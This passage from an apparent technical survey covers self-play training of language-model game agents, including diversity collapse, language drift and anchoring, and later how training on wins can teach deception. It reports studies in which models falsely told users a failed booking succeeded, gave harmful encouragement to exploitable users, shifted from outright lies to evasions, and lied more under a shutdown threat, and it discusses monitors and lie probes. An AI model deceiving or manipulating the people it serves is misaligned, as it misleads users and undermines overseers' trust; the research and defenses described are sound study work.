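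Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a similar result for models that retrain on selected outputs. The average reward rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, the variance shrinks to zero, and the model converges on the highest-reward outputs that the initial model could already produce. Scores in Deal or No Deal had indeed levelled off or begun to fall by the tenth round, but you can't tell from a plateau alone whether a model has found the best play or just stopped producing alternatives.

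A model's average score in games with copies of itself can also stay level while its average with people falls. Liao and colleagues started one version of self-play from a model trained on GPT-4's games. Under mixed scoring, its average with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds of self-play, then fell to 3.6 in the third. Its average with copies of itself stayed between 5.5 and 5.8 throughout. Each human average probably rests on only about 50 games, but a fall of 2.2 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

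Training can also remove more variety from a model's moves than better play requires. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) measured this variety on tic-tac-toe and three variants, where a program can list every best move. They used *action entropy*, −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, which is 1 bit if a model splits its choices evenly between two moves and 0.29 bits if it picks one of them 95% of the time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy one best move for each position. Its entropy often collapsed before it had learned to play accurately, and fell further than accurate play required.

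Training on all the best moves preserved much more variety. The version that wrote out its reasoning was about as accurate as one trained on single moves, but the version that answered directly was often less accurate. Reasoning by itself tended to narrow play. It lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without improving accuracy. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning amplifies a slight initial preference. A trainer can't list every good speech in Werewolf, but can at least keep several different winning speeches for similar situations.

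A trainer should also compare each batch with earlier rounds. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), methods that enforce variety only within the current batch let a model cycle between a few modes from round to round. Measures of variety based on overlapping words also fail to detect when tasks that look different exercise the same skill.

Another remedy is to select by more than one standard. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that picks one of two rewards at random each time it selects an output. Suppose each reward is used half the time and favours the other's best outputs at most a tenth as strongly as its own. In the long run, each reward's best outputs keep between 44% and 56% of the probability. The proof assumes perfect retraining and two clearly separate kinds of good output. In a game, the trainer might select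 some dialogues for their score and others for clarity, but the model would then train on some that scored less well.

### Drift from human language

Players can score well in a game without using ordinary English. If two copies of a model start using a word in the same new sense, they still understand each other. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes *language drift* as the slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that train only to complete a task. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents' messages drifted away from human language but remained useful to the agents.

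Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with small neural networks in the original *Deal or No Deal?* study. When they trained both players, the players' language diverged from human language. They therefore trained only one player, against a fixed partner that imitated people, and gave it one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

These precautions limited the drift. One sign of drift is a rise in *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. The model's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues note that different bargaining decisions could explain part of the rise.

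Keeping the partner fixed protects the language, but it also lets the model exploit that partner. Training raised the model's average score against the fixed partner from 5.4 to 7.1, while its score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The models trained to maximise their score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner often gave in, but people were more likely to walk away.

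Lu and colleagues' remedy, *seeded iterated learning*, separates the two goals. The trainer copies the model, trains the copy to complete the task, and then trains the original to imitate text that the copy produces. The next cycle starts from the updated original. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) suggests that the imitation step acts as a bottleneck that passes on well-formed language more easily than drifted language. The method improved both language and task completion in a translation game, but every cycle requires two rounds of training.

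Large language models may be more resistant to this problem. Liao and colleagues trained both sides for ten rounds without human dialogues, and under mixed and shared scoring the models still did much better with people than they had before training. The researchers suggest that ten rounds may be too few for the problem to appear, or that a model pretrained on text by many people behaves more like a varied population than one player.

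Current models can still develop private conventions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found that in a communication game, pairs of models and pairs of people both came to use shorter messages and make fewer mistakes, but mixed pairs of a person and a model did not. When the researchers prompted the models to write more like people, their messages became as short as those between people, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate. Message length is therefore a poor test of whether people can understand an agent.

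### When somebody always wins

*One Model, All Roles* gives every player on the winning side of a Werewolf game a reward of 1 and every loser 0, with a discount for players who leave early. If all the copies of the model start mixing two languages in their speeches, one side still wins, and its players get the full reward for muddled speeches.

A baseline doesn't solve this, because it gives the losers' muddled speeches a negative advantage that balances the winners' positive one. On average, training then neither encourages nor discourages muddled speech. A zero-sum result measures only differences between the players, so it can't penalise a fault they all share. Text that doesn't affect the result can then get worse, as the written reasoning did in SPIRAL without separate baselines. Shared scoring gives some protection, because players who can't understand each other reach no deal and both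 score zero.

The small models in *One Model, All Roles* often repeated the game's instructions, copied other players or mixed languages. The researchers used three countermeasures.

1. **Human games first.** Imitating the expert games gave the model readable speeches and the right format before self-play began.
2. **A filter on every turn.** GPT-5 checked whether each utterance sounded natural for a player, contained at least some reasoning, followed the format and avoided the known faults. Turns that failed earned nothing.
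3. **Early stopping.** The researchers ended training when many turns failed the filter, when reward hacking became severe, or when the model's entropy kept rising.

They report that training failed easily without these measures, but they don't test each one separately, so it isn't clear which are needed. Their use of entropy also shows why a trainer should watch for both falls and rises, since falling entropy is a sign of narrowing and a steady rise can mean that the model's output is becoming nonsense.

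### Retraining on generated text

*Model collapse* is the decline of models that train repeatedly on their own output. Rare kinds of text disappear first because a finite sample may not include them, and each new model copies the errors of the one before.

Whether models get worse when trained on earlier models' output depends largely on whether the trainer keeps the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, later models got worse and worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the researchers instead added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the originals, later models did at least as well as the first. Later models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew to the same size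 but contained only generated stories.

Their analysis of simple linear models helps explain the difference. The table shows how the error grows, as a multiple of the error from one fit to the original data.

| Training data in each round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | 10 | 100 |
| Generated data only, but more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all generated data so far | at most about 1.55 | at most about 1.63 |

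In the last row, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the dataset when they arrive, so their contribution to the squared error is about 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total squared error stays bounded. This guarantee doesn't cover every kind of model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data, their image models still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

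Game training differs from these experiments in two ways. The trainer usually updates an existing model, which keeps much of what it learned from human text, instead of starting again from random weights. The trainer also selects which games to learn from, which can make the model improve when it would otherwise get worse.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested selection with a model that drew handwritten digits. The model began with 500 real images and retrained on its own drawings for 40 rounds. Without selection, the drawings became much worse and less varied. When an outside verifier rejected the poor ones, they became about as clear as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But Yi and colleagues also proved, for linear models, that the model eventually converges on the verifier's own estimate of the correct model,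 so a biased verifier can reverse the early gains. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

A game program always identifies the winner correctly, but it doesn't check whether a speech was sensible. If a language model does that checking, the agent's speeches will drift over many rounds of training towards what that model rates highly.

Keeping some human data in every round limits how far the agent can move from the original data. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward can still rise above its starting level under this limit. If human games make up 20% of each training set and the model copies the set perfectly, any opening or mistake keeps at least 20% of its frequency among people. One that appears in 10% of human games can't fall below 2% of the model's games.

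### Tying the model to human play

A penalty for leaving the reference model limits drift without adding data. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, researchers used such a penalty to keep agents close to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, studied the version without talking, where players still have to cooperate through their moves. Each player in their method maximises

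u(π) − λ × KL(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the expected score of policy π, τ is a policy that imitates people, and KL measures how far π has moved from τ. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected score of move *a*, the best policy under this rule chooses moves in proportion to

τ(a) × e<sup>Q(a)/λ</sup>.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 points more. The agent plays B 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. A small λ lets the agent correct a human mistake but also adopt conventions that people don't share.

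The next table compares agents by their average score in games against a varied group of other agents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, and the standard errors are about one percentage point.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and source of candidate moves throughout self-play | 20% |
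| Diplodocus, two versions | Anchor throughout training | 28% and 29% |

Starting from human play made little difference unless something kept the agent close to it. The agents also searched for moves in different ways, but DORA and DNVI still did far worse when every agent used the same search. In a tournament with 62 people, where each game had one agent and six human players, the Diplodocus agents averaged 27% and 26% and DORA averaged 13%, with standard errors of three or four points.

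These agents didn't use language, but Bakhtin and colleagues argue that language makes the problem worse, because self-play from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. Like DNVI, a language model that trains by self-play without a penalty starts from human data, but nothing keeps it close to that data.

An anchor also slows useful changes. A penalty on the model's text discourages harmless rewording as well as bad habits, and a human anchor requires enough human games to imitate. The trainer also has to keep the same reference model, because replacing it after every round means the penalty limits each step but not the total distance. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in an idealised form of selection, *t* rounds have the same effect as training once with a penalty of strength 1/*t*, so ten rounds correspond to a penalty of only 0.1.

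### What the other remedies cost

The usual way to mix in outside data is to add an imitation loss, as Cheng and colleagues did with ordinary instructions and answers. A larger weight on this loss protects the model's language better but limits how much it can improve at the game. Human games are expensive to collect, and they show how people play with each other, which may differ from how they play with the agent. Ordinary instruction data is easier to get but doesn't show the model how to play.

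Past versions of the model may add less variety than the trainer hopes. *PopGen* (2026) found that in two simple cooperative games, older versions differed from the newest mainly in skill and followed the same conventions. Separate training runs with new random seeds didn't reliably add variety either. In one game, two players had to meet at one of four landmarks, and the researchers trained four pairs in each of five experiments. The pairs covered all four landmarks in only one experiment, and in another they all chose the same one. This isn't strong evidence of collapse, because pairs that chose at random would cover all four only 9% of the time.

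**Quality filters.** A nine-player Werewolf game has about 35 turns, so a judge that checks every turn has to make about 17,500 checks for a round of 500 games. A strict filter may also remove good but unusual speeches, which would narrow the training data further.

**Stopping early** saves computing time but gives up any later improvement. The trainer also needs a measure from outside self-play to know when to stop. It is safest to save the weights from every round, choose the version that does best against outside opponents, and test it again with new games, because it may have scored best by luck.

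### What to log every round

Most of these quantities come from stored games or a fixed set of human games. Only the last requires new games.

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How often each known strategy appears | A useful strategy falls to zero |
| Dialogue length, vocabulary and action entropy, compared with all earlier rounds | A steady fall, or entropy that keeps rising |
| Spread of scores within the batch | Nearly every game scores the same, so selection has little left to work with |
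| Perplexity on human games kept out of training, and how often the model's most probable move matches the human's | Perplexity rises or the match rate falls |
| Distance from the original reference model | It keeps growing while outside scores stay flat |
| Share of turns that fail the quality filter, with a random sample for a person to read | The share rises, or the reader finds faults that the filter missed |
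| Score against copies and against an outside opponent kept out of training | The score against copies holds steady or rises while the other falls |

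## Deception and other habits learned from winning

Training on wins strengthens any habit that helps to win, including dishonest ones such as inventing details in a sales pitch.

Suppose a model writes two pitches for each product and learns to copy the one that customers prefer. At first, 2% of its pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the model copies the winners perfectly, the share of pitches with an invented detail rises to about 2.4% after one round and 11% after ten.

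### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of this kind of training with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each message had to be based on a real product description, biography or article, and the models were instructed to stay truthful.

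For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou tried two training methods. Filtered imitation trained the model to copy the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback did this too, but also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained version for the simulated audience's approval. The table shows the trained model's win rate in percentage points above 50%.

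| Task | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, imitation | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

People liked the results too. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the sales pitches of Llama trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time.

GPT-4o then checked every message for harmful content. The next table shows the share of messages that it flagged.

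| Harm | Model | Untrained | Imitation | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
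| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

El and Zou's summary gives the increases as percentages of these small starting rates, which makes them look larger. The reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 messages to 27 out of 1,024. The difference has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. GPT-4o graded the messages three times, and in two of those gradings the untrained and trained models had exactly the same rate.

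The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is much better supported. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, a difference of four standard errors. But Llama's fell from about 80 to 57 on the same task while its posts became more popular, so winning more approval didn't require more false statements.

Two of the three headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from filtered imitation, but the 14% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, though Qwen gained only 2.4 points in the run that produced those increases.

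Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, so the direction of the results is more convincing than most of the individual figures. But the pattern depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

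Some of the false statements look more like carelessness than planned deception. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post raised a death toll from 78 to 80. El and Zou didn't test whether such details won votes. The model may have learned to write more specific messages and invented the details it didn't have.

### When the listener gives the score

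A model that talks with the person who rates it has more opportunity to influence the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk with simulated users over many rounds. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations desirable and the worst-rated sixteenth unacceptable, then trained the model on both groups with KTO.

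In one setting, the user asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for habits such as drinking or gambling. The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations, and the bad habits appeared within a few rounds.

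The model also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, it identified them from their background notes and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that trainers of game-playing agents also use. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

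The experiment shows that KTO can find and strengthen a manipulative habit that was very rare at first. The researchers found similar results with a form of filtered imitation, which suggests that the cause was the feedback and not KTO itself. Because they designed the simulated users to be exploitable, the experiment doesn't show how common such users are.

Many of the turn labels described earlier depend on the votes, beliefs or opinions of listeners, which a language agent can manipulate. The agent can't use persuasion to make a game program record a false win.

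### Habits of a hidden-role player

Ye et al.'s Werewolf model apparently became better at deceiving GPT-4o, but their figures don't separate lies from other tactics. He et al. examined tactics directly, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label what their 4-billion-parameter model did in each public speech across 720 test games.

| Share of the hidden side's speeches | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
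|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse a player the speaker knows is innocent | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| State something the speaker knows is false* | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Contain a white lie, such as pretending to agree | 10% | 6% | 3% |

*Leaving out one game, in which hidden players win by copying the others' descriptions.

He et al. suggest that the model came to prefer accusations because the game record can't disprove them. A player who says "I find Robert suspicious" is safer than one who misreports a vote.

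The tactics seem to have suited one particular opponent, Gemma-3-27B, which the model had trained against. The model's win rate on the hidden side rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B, but stayed at 37.5% against an opponent not used in training. On the majority side, whose players have to find the hidden ones, its win rate rose by about 16 points against both.

The agents also learned to copy each other's speeches. The share of speeches that nearly repeated an earlier one rose from 19% to 52% after 120 updates, then fell to 24% by the end of training. In one Werewolf game, the Seer complained that two players were targeting Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the complaint word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. Repeating a speech is a good way for copies of the same model to coordinate a vote, but people would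 find it very odd.

### How often models deceive without this training

Current models already deceive in games, so training on games can't be the cause of all the deception seen afterwards. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models that had received no special training for the game.

Four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is the "death room". A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two players in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. A player who enters the death room loses a point. One player knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone does. All four can exchange messages before they choose.

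The informed player deceived the others in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models weren't less deceptive than the smaller ones.

This definition of deception is broad enough to include staying silent. The prompt had told the informed player to maximise its score and that its knowledge was secret. Most often, the informed player either suggested the death room to somebody else or said nothing while another player headed there. It made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 games.

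When a small change to the prompt let all the players know that one of them had the information, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of games in which a player made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed player denied having the information. Casey and colleagues think this happened because the other players pressed the informed player to speak up.

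Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal had little effect on any model except Claude Opus 5, which still deceived in 76% of its games. The models may have taken the danger less seriously because it was part of a game.

These results mean that the starting model matters to a trainer, because one that deceives in 6% of games can become much more deceptive, while one that already deceives in every game can't get any worse by this measure.

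### Whether deception spreads outside the game

A model could learn to bluff in Werewolf and remain honest elsewhere, because the players all expect lies and the prompt states the rules and the model's role. Training can attach a habit to a narrow cue, as it did when Williams and colleagues' model manipulated only 2% of users. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) accepts that deception is of minimal concern in a closed setting where the participants know about it in advance, but argues that techniques for winning false trust in a game transfer directly to fraud and impersonation. This is an argument about possible misuse, and the paper does not measure how a trained model behaves outside the game.

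Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from 0%. According to *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing as little as 1% of misaligned examples into an ordinary training set produced dishonest behaviour.

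One proposed explanation is that narrow training changes the kind of character the model plays. If so, rewarding thousands of lies might teach it to play a liar. But insecure code harms a user who hasn't agreed to it, while a Werewolf player who lies is following the rules. The model may treat these cases very differently, so we can't infer from the insecure-code experiments what game training will do.

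He and colleagues tested this directly in November 2026 by running their game-trained model on 290 dialogues outside the games. The dialogues came from *AI-LieDar* (2024), a collection of scenarios in which telling the truth conflicts with achieving a goal. In one scenario, the model represents a company whose product has a faulty zipper, and concealing the problem or being evasive about it counts as a partial lie.

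| Model | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning games | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outright falsehoods fell by about 16 points during reinforcement learning, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But evasions replaced them, and the model was truthful about as often as before. A similar change occurred inside the games, where statements that others could disprove were replaced by ones they couldn't. A style of deception therefore spread beyond the games, with no clear increase in the total amount of deception.

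The test covers one training run of one small model. GPT-6-Luna both played the human in the dialogues and judged the answers. Because He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on games without deception, the change may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from bluffing. The dialogues also give the model a reason to lie, so they don't show whether it would lie without one.

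### Marking statements as true or false

A win by lying gets the same outcome label as a win by good reasoning. A game program can supply a second label, because it stores every player's true role and everything each player has been told. Adding this label takes three steps.

1. A language model picks out the factual claims in a speech.
2. The program compares each claim with the true roles and events.
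3. If the claim is false, the program checks whether the speaker had the information to know better.

The table shows some invented examples from Werewolf, in which Player 3 is innocent.

| Speaker | Claim | True? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | "I am the Seer." | No, and the speaker knows it | Lie |
| Villager | "Player 3 is a werewolf." | No, but the speaker can't know | Honest mistake |
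| Werewolf | "Player 3 hasn't accused anyone all day." | Yes | True, but perhaps misleading |

These labels don't depend on who won or whom the listeners believed. In the game against people described earlier, labels based on votes marked Player 7's false claim to be the Seer as desirable because it worked, whereas a truth label would mark it as a lie.

The first step needs care, because a language model may report claims that the speaker never made. He and colleagues required their labelling model to quote the words behind each label, and dropped the 68 labels out of 19,798 whose quotations weren't in the speech. They also told it what each role could know, so that a villager's wrong accusation counted as a mistake.

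Other ways of telling whether a player lied are weaker. WOLF, another Werewolf test, relied on speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what players said they would do next with what they did, though a mismatch may be a change of plan rather than a lie. The two differed 44% of the time when players had no permission to lie and 65% when they did.

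In Twenty Questions, the model thinks of an object and the other player guesses it, so there may be no record of the object to check the model's answers against. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made several copies of the conversation and asked about a different object in each. A model that answers "no" in every copy must be lying in one of them. The three models they tested lied in at most 1.3% of games when the prompt only described how they could lose. When the prompt also included a threat to shut down the loser, Qwen-3-235B lied in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

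### Penalising and detecting lies

The simplest use of truth labels is to subtract a penalty for each lie from the game's result:

reward = R − λ × (number of statements marked as lies).

The trainer should set λ, the penalty for each statement the checker marks as a lie, high enough that lying lowers the agent's expected reward. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and one lie raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. The lie adds 0.2 to the expected reward before the penalty. If the checker catches 80% of lies but also wrongly marks 5% of honest statements, replacing an honest statement with a lie adds 0.75λ to the expected penalty. To deter the lie, λ must be greater than 0.2 / 0.75, or about 0.27.

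*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. If the expected penalty for deception is larger than the gain from it, the agent does best by being honest. This holds even when the checker is imperfect, as long as its errors are too small to make a false report look better than a correct one.

Their method also makes the checks harder to evade. A monitor model checks the whole record for deception, and a separate verifier must confirm each finding before the agent loses any reward. The monitor trains alongside the agent, so it can learn to detect new forms of deception. The method reduced deception in role-playing, search and shopping tasks, but the researchers didn't test it on a hidden-role game.

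Penalising every lie in Werewolf would stop the werewolves from bluffing, so the villagers would get no practice at catching liars. A trainer who wants an honest agent can have another model play the werewolves, train only on the villagers' turns, and penalise lies there. Villagers sometimes lie too. For example, the crewmates in Sarkar and colleagues' work, who are the equivalent of villagers, made up evidence against the real imposter.

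Honesty can also lower an agent's score. Casey and colleagues tried two existing methods for making Qwen3.6-27B more honest in their room game, without training it on the game itself. Deception fell from 86% of games to 0% with one method and 6% with the other. But the share of games in which the model got a food room to itself also fell, from 80% to 27% and 37% respectively, partly because the other players responded faster and could act on its warnings first.

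The trainer can avoid some of this conflict by choosing games where lying doesn't improve a player's results. *When Agents Lie* (2026) followed models over ten rounds of six repeated games. Claude quickly became more honest in two of them, apparently because deception led to poor results. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where each player benefits if somebody else makes a sacrifice, GPT broke its promises in 10% of cases at first and more than 33% later.

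Truth labels can also help train a lie detector that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One common kind, a *linear probe*, is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to separate lies from true statements. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites work by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who detected deception this way in a text version of Among Us.

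If all the lies in a probe's training examples come from werewolves and all the true statements come from villagers, the probe may learn only to recognise who is a werewolf. So the trainer should include both true and false statements by the same player in the same role.

### Misleading truths and honest mistakes

Labelling statements as true or false misses most of the deception in these studies. A check for false statements would have found a lie in only one of Casey and colleagues' 392 original games, although the informed player deceived the others in 73% of them. *Lies We Can See* reports that models in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of deception in Among Us, mostly used evasive language. Penalising only false statements could make evasion more common, because models could still deceive that way without a penalty.

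Measuring what listeners believe can catch some statements that are true but misleading. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) scores a speaker by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. This score matched human judgments of deception better than the other measures tested, and using it as a training reward substantially reduced deception. In a hidden-role game, the belief questions that Sarkar and colleagues used to reward speeches would provide the same information. But a listener can misunderstand an honest speaker, who would then lose reward for the listener's mistake.

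As with the rules for labelling votes, a penalty for every false statement also punishes honest, well-reasoned accusations that turn out to be wrong, so villagers may learn to keep quiet. Checking statements against what the speaker knew prevents this for claims about roles and private information. It works less well for opinions, because the game program has no record of what a villager suspects and can't tell sincere accusations from insincere ones.

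## Checking that the training worked

Once training ends, the trainer needs separate tests to find out whether the agent is any good, starting with games against new opponents.

### New opponents, in every seat

Copies of an agent always split the wins in a zero-sum game, so their win rate doesn't show whether training worked. In a cooperative game, copies can score higher by relying on conventions that other partners don't share. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) trained agents on stored games of Hanabi, and they kept scoring well with copies but much worse with unfamiliar partners. These agents weren't language models, but the reversed proposals in Deal or No Deal were the same kind of failure.

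Yuan and colleagues tested their MARSHAL models in 1,000 games against strong programs, which either searched ahead or followed a strategy calculated from game theory. For Hanabi, they reported how the models scored when playing with copies of themselves, so that result doesn't show whether the models could cooperate with other partners.

The agent should play every seat equally often in its test games. The MARSHAL model trained on tic-tac-toe scored 75.3 when it moved first and 32.1 when it moved second. If it had moved first in 60% of games instead of half, its average would have risen by 4.3 points with no change in skill.

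In games with unequal teams, a gain on one side can hide a loss on the other. In *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, GPT-5-mini played three hidden-role games, wrote a playbook of advice from the records, and then played again with the playbook in its prompt. After one round, the minority side's win rate rose from 24% to 36% when that side had the playbook. But when the majority side had it, its win rate fell from 76% to 66%. An agent that plays both sides equally often would have gained about one point overall.

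### Enough games

The standard error of a win rate p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, two standard errors come to about 1/√n, or ten percentage points for 100 games and five for 400. The trainer therefore needs about 400 games to tell an observed win rate of 55% from 50%, and about 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

Comparing an agent before and after training is harder, because both win rates are uncertain. The last column assumes each version plays the stated number of games against the same outside opponent.

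| Games | Margin for one win rate | Margin for the difference between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 800 | 3.5 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 1.4 points |

These margins assume the games are independent. If a trainer plays each deal twice with the seats swapped, the two games share the luck of the deal, so it's safer to average their results and count each pair once. If the trainer also turns off random sampling, repeating a deal may produce the same game.

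The saved version with the highest win rate needs to be tested again on new games, because its score was probably raised by luck. If ten versions all have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 400 games, the highest score will be about 54% on average.

### Games with people

People misread messages, get impatient and change their approach during a session, which other language models may not do. But games with people are expensive, so the samples are often too small. For instance, the nine-player Werewolf model won 12 of 20 games, which gives its win rate a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

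A trainer can learn more from a small group by having each person play with two different agents and comparing that person's scores, so that differences in skill between participants don't skew the result. Mirakhor used this design for Hanabi and found that the new agent worked with people about as well as a leading earlier one. Half the participants should start with one agent and half with the other, since people improve with practice. The trainer also learns less from ten games with one person than from one game with each of ten people.

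### Changed rules

An agent may have learned a game in general or only the exact version it trained on. Yuan and colleagues trained one model on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert and another by self-play. The model trained against the expert scored 88.0 when moving first at tic-tac-toe, and the self-play model scored 75.3. At Connect Four, which neither had trained on, the self-play model did better, scoring 30.7 to the other model's 20.4. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games.

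In GameSmith, Li and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 54 held-back variants of its games. A third had new symbols, a third had a new rule and a third had a new size. Their 4-billion-parameter model first learned to copy a larger model's play, then trained by self-play. Against an ordinary model of the same size, it won 39.7% of best-of-three series before self-play and 42.5% after. Each figure comes from about 700 series, so the difference is only about one standard error, and self-play may have done little to improve the model's skill at unfamiliar variants.

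The trainer should count illegal moves separately, because a model can win more often just by learning to finish its games, without playing them any better. In SPIRAL, the untrained model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game absent from training, and the trained model won 99.8%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6% without any training on games. Pig Dice accounted for about 17 points of the 41-point rise in the trained model's average over six games.

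Some changes to the rules test whether an agent understands why a clue matters. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, who benefits from looking suspicious. A villager who has only learned to vote for the most suspicious player will often help the Jester.

### The skill behind the win

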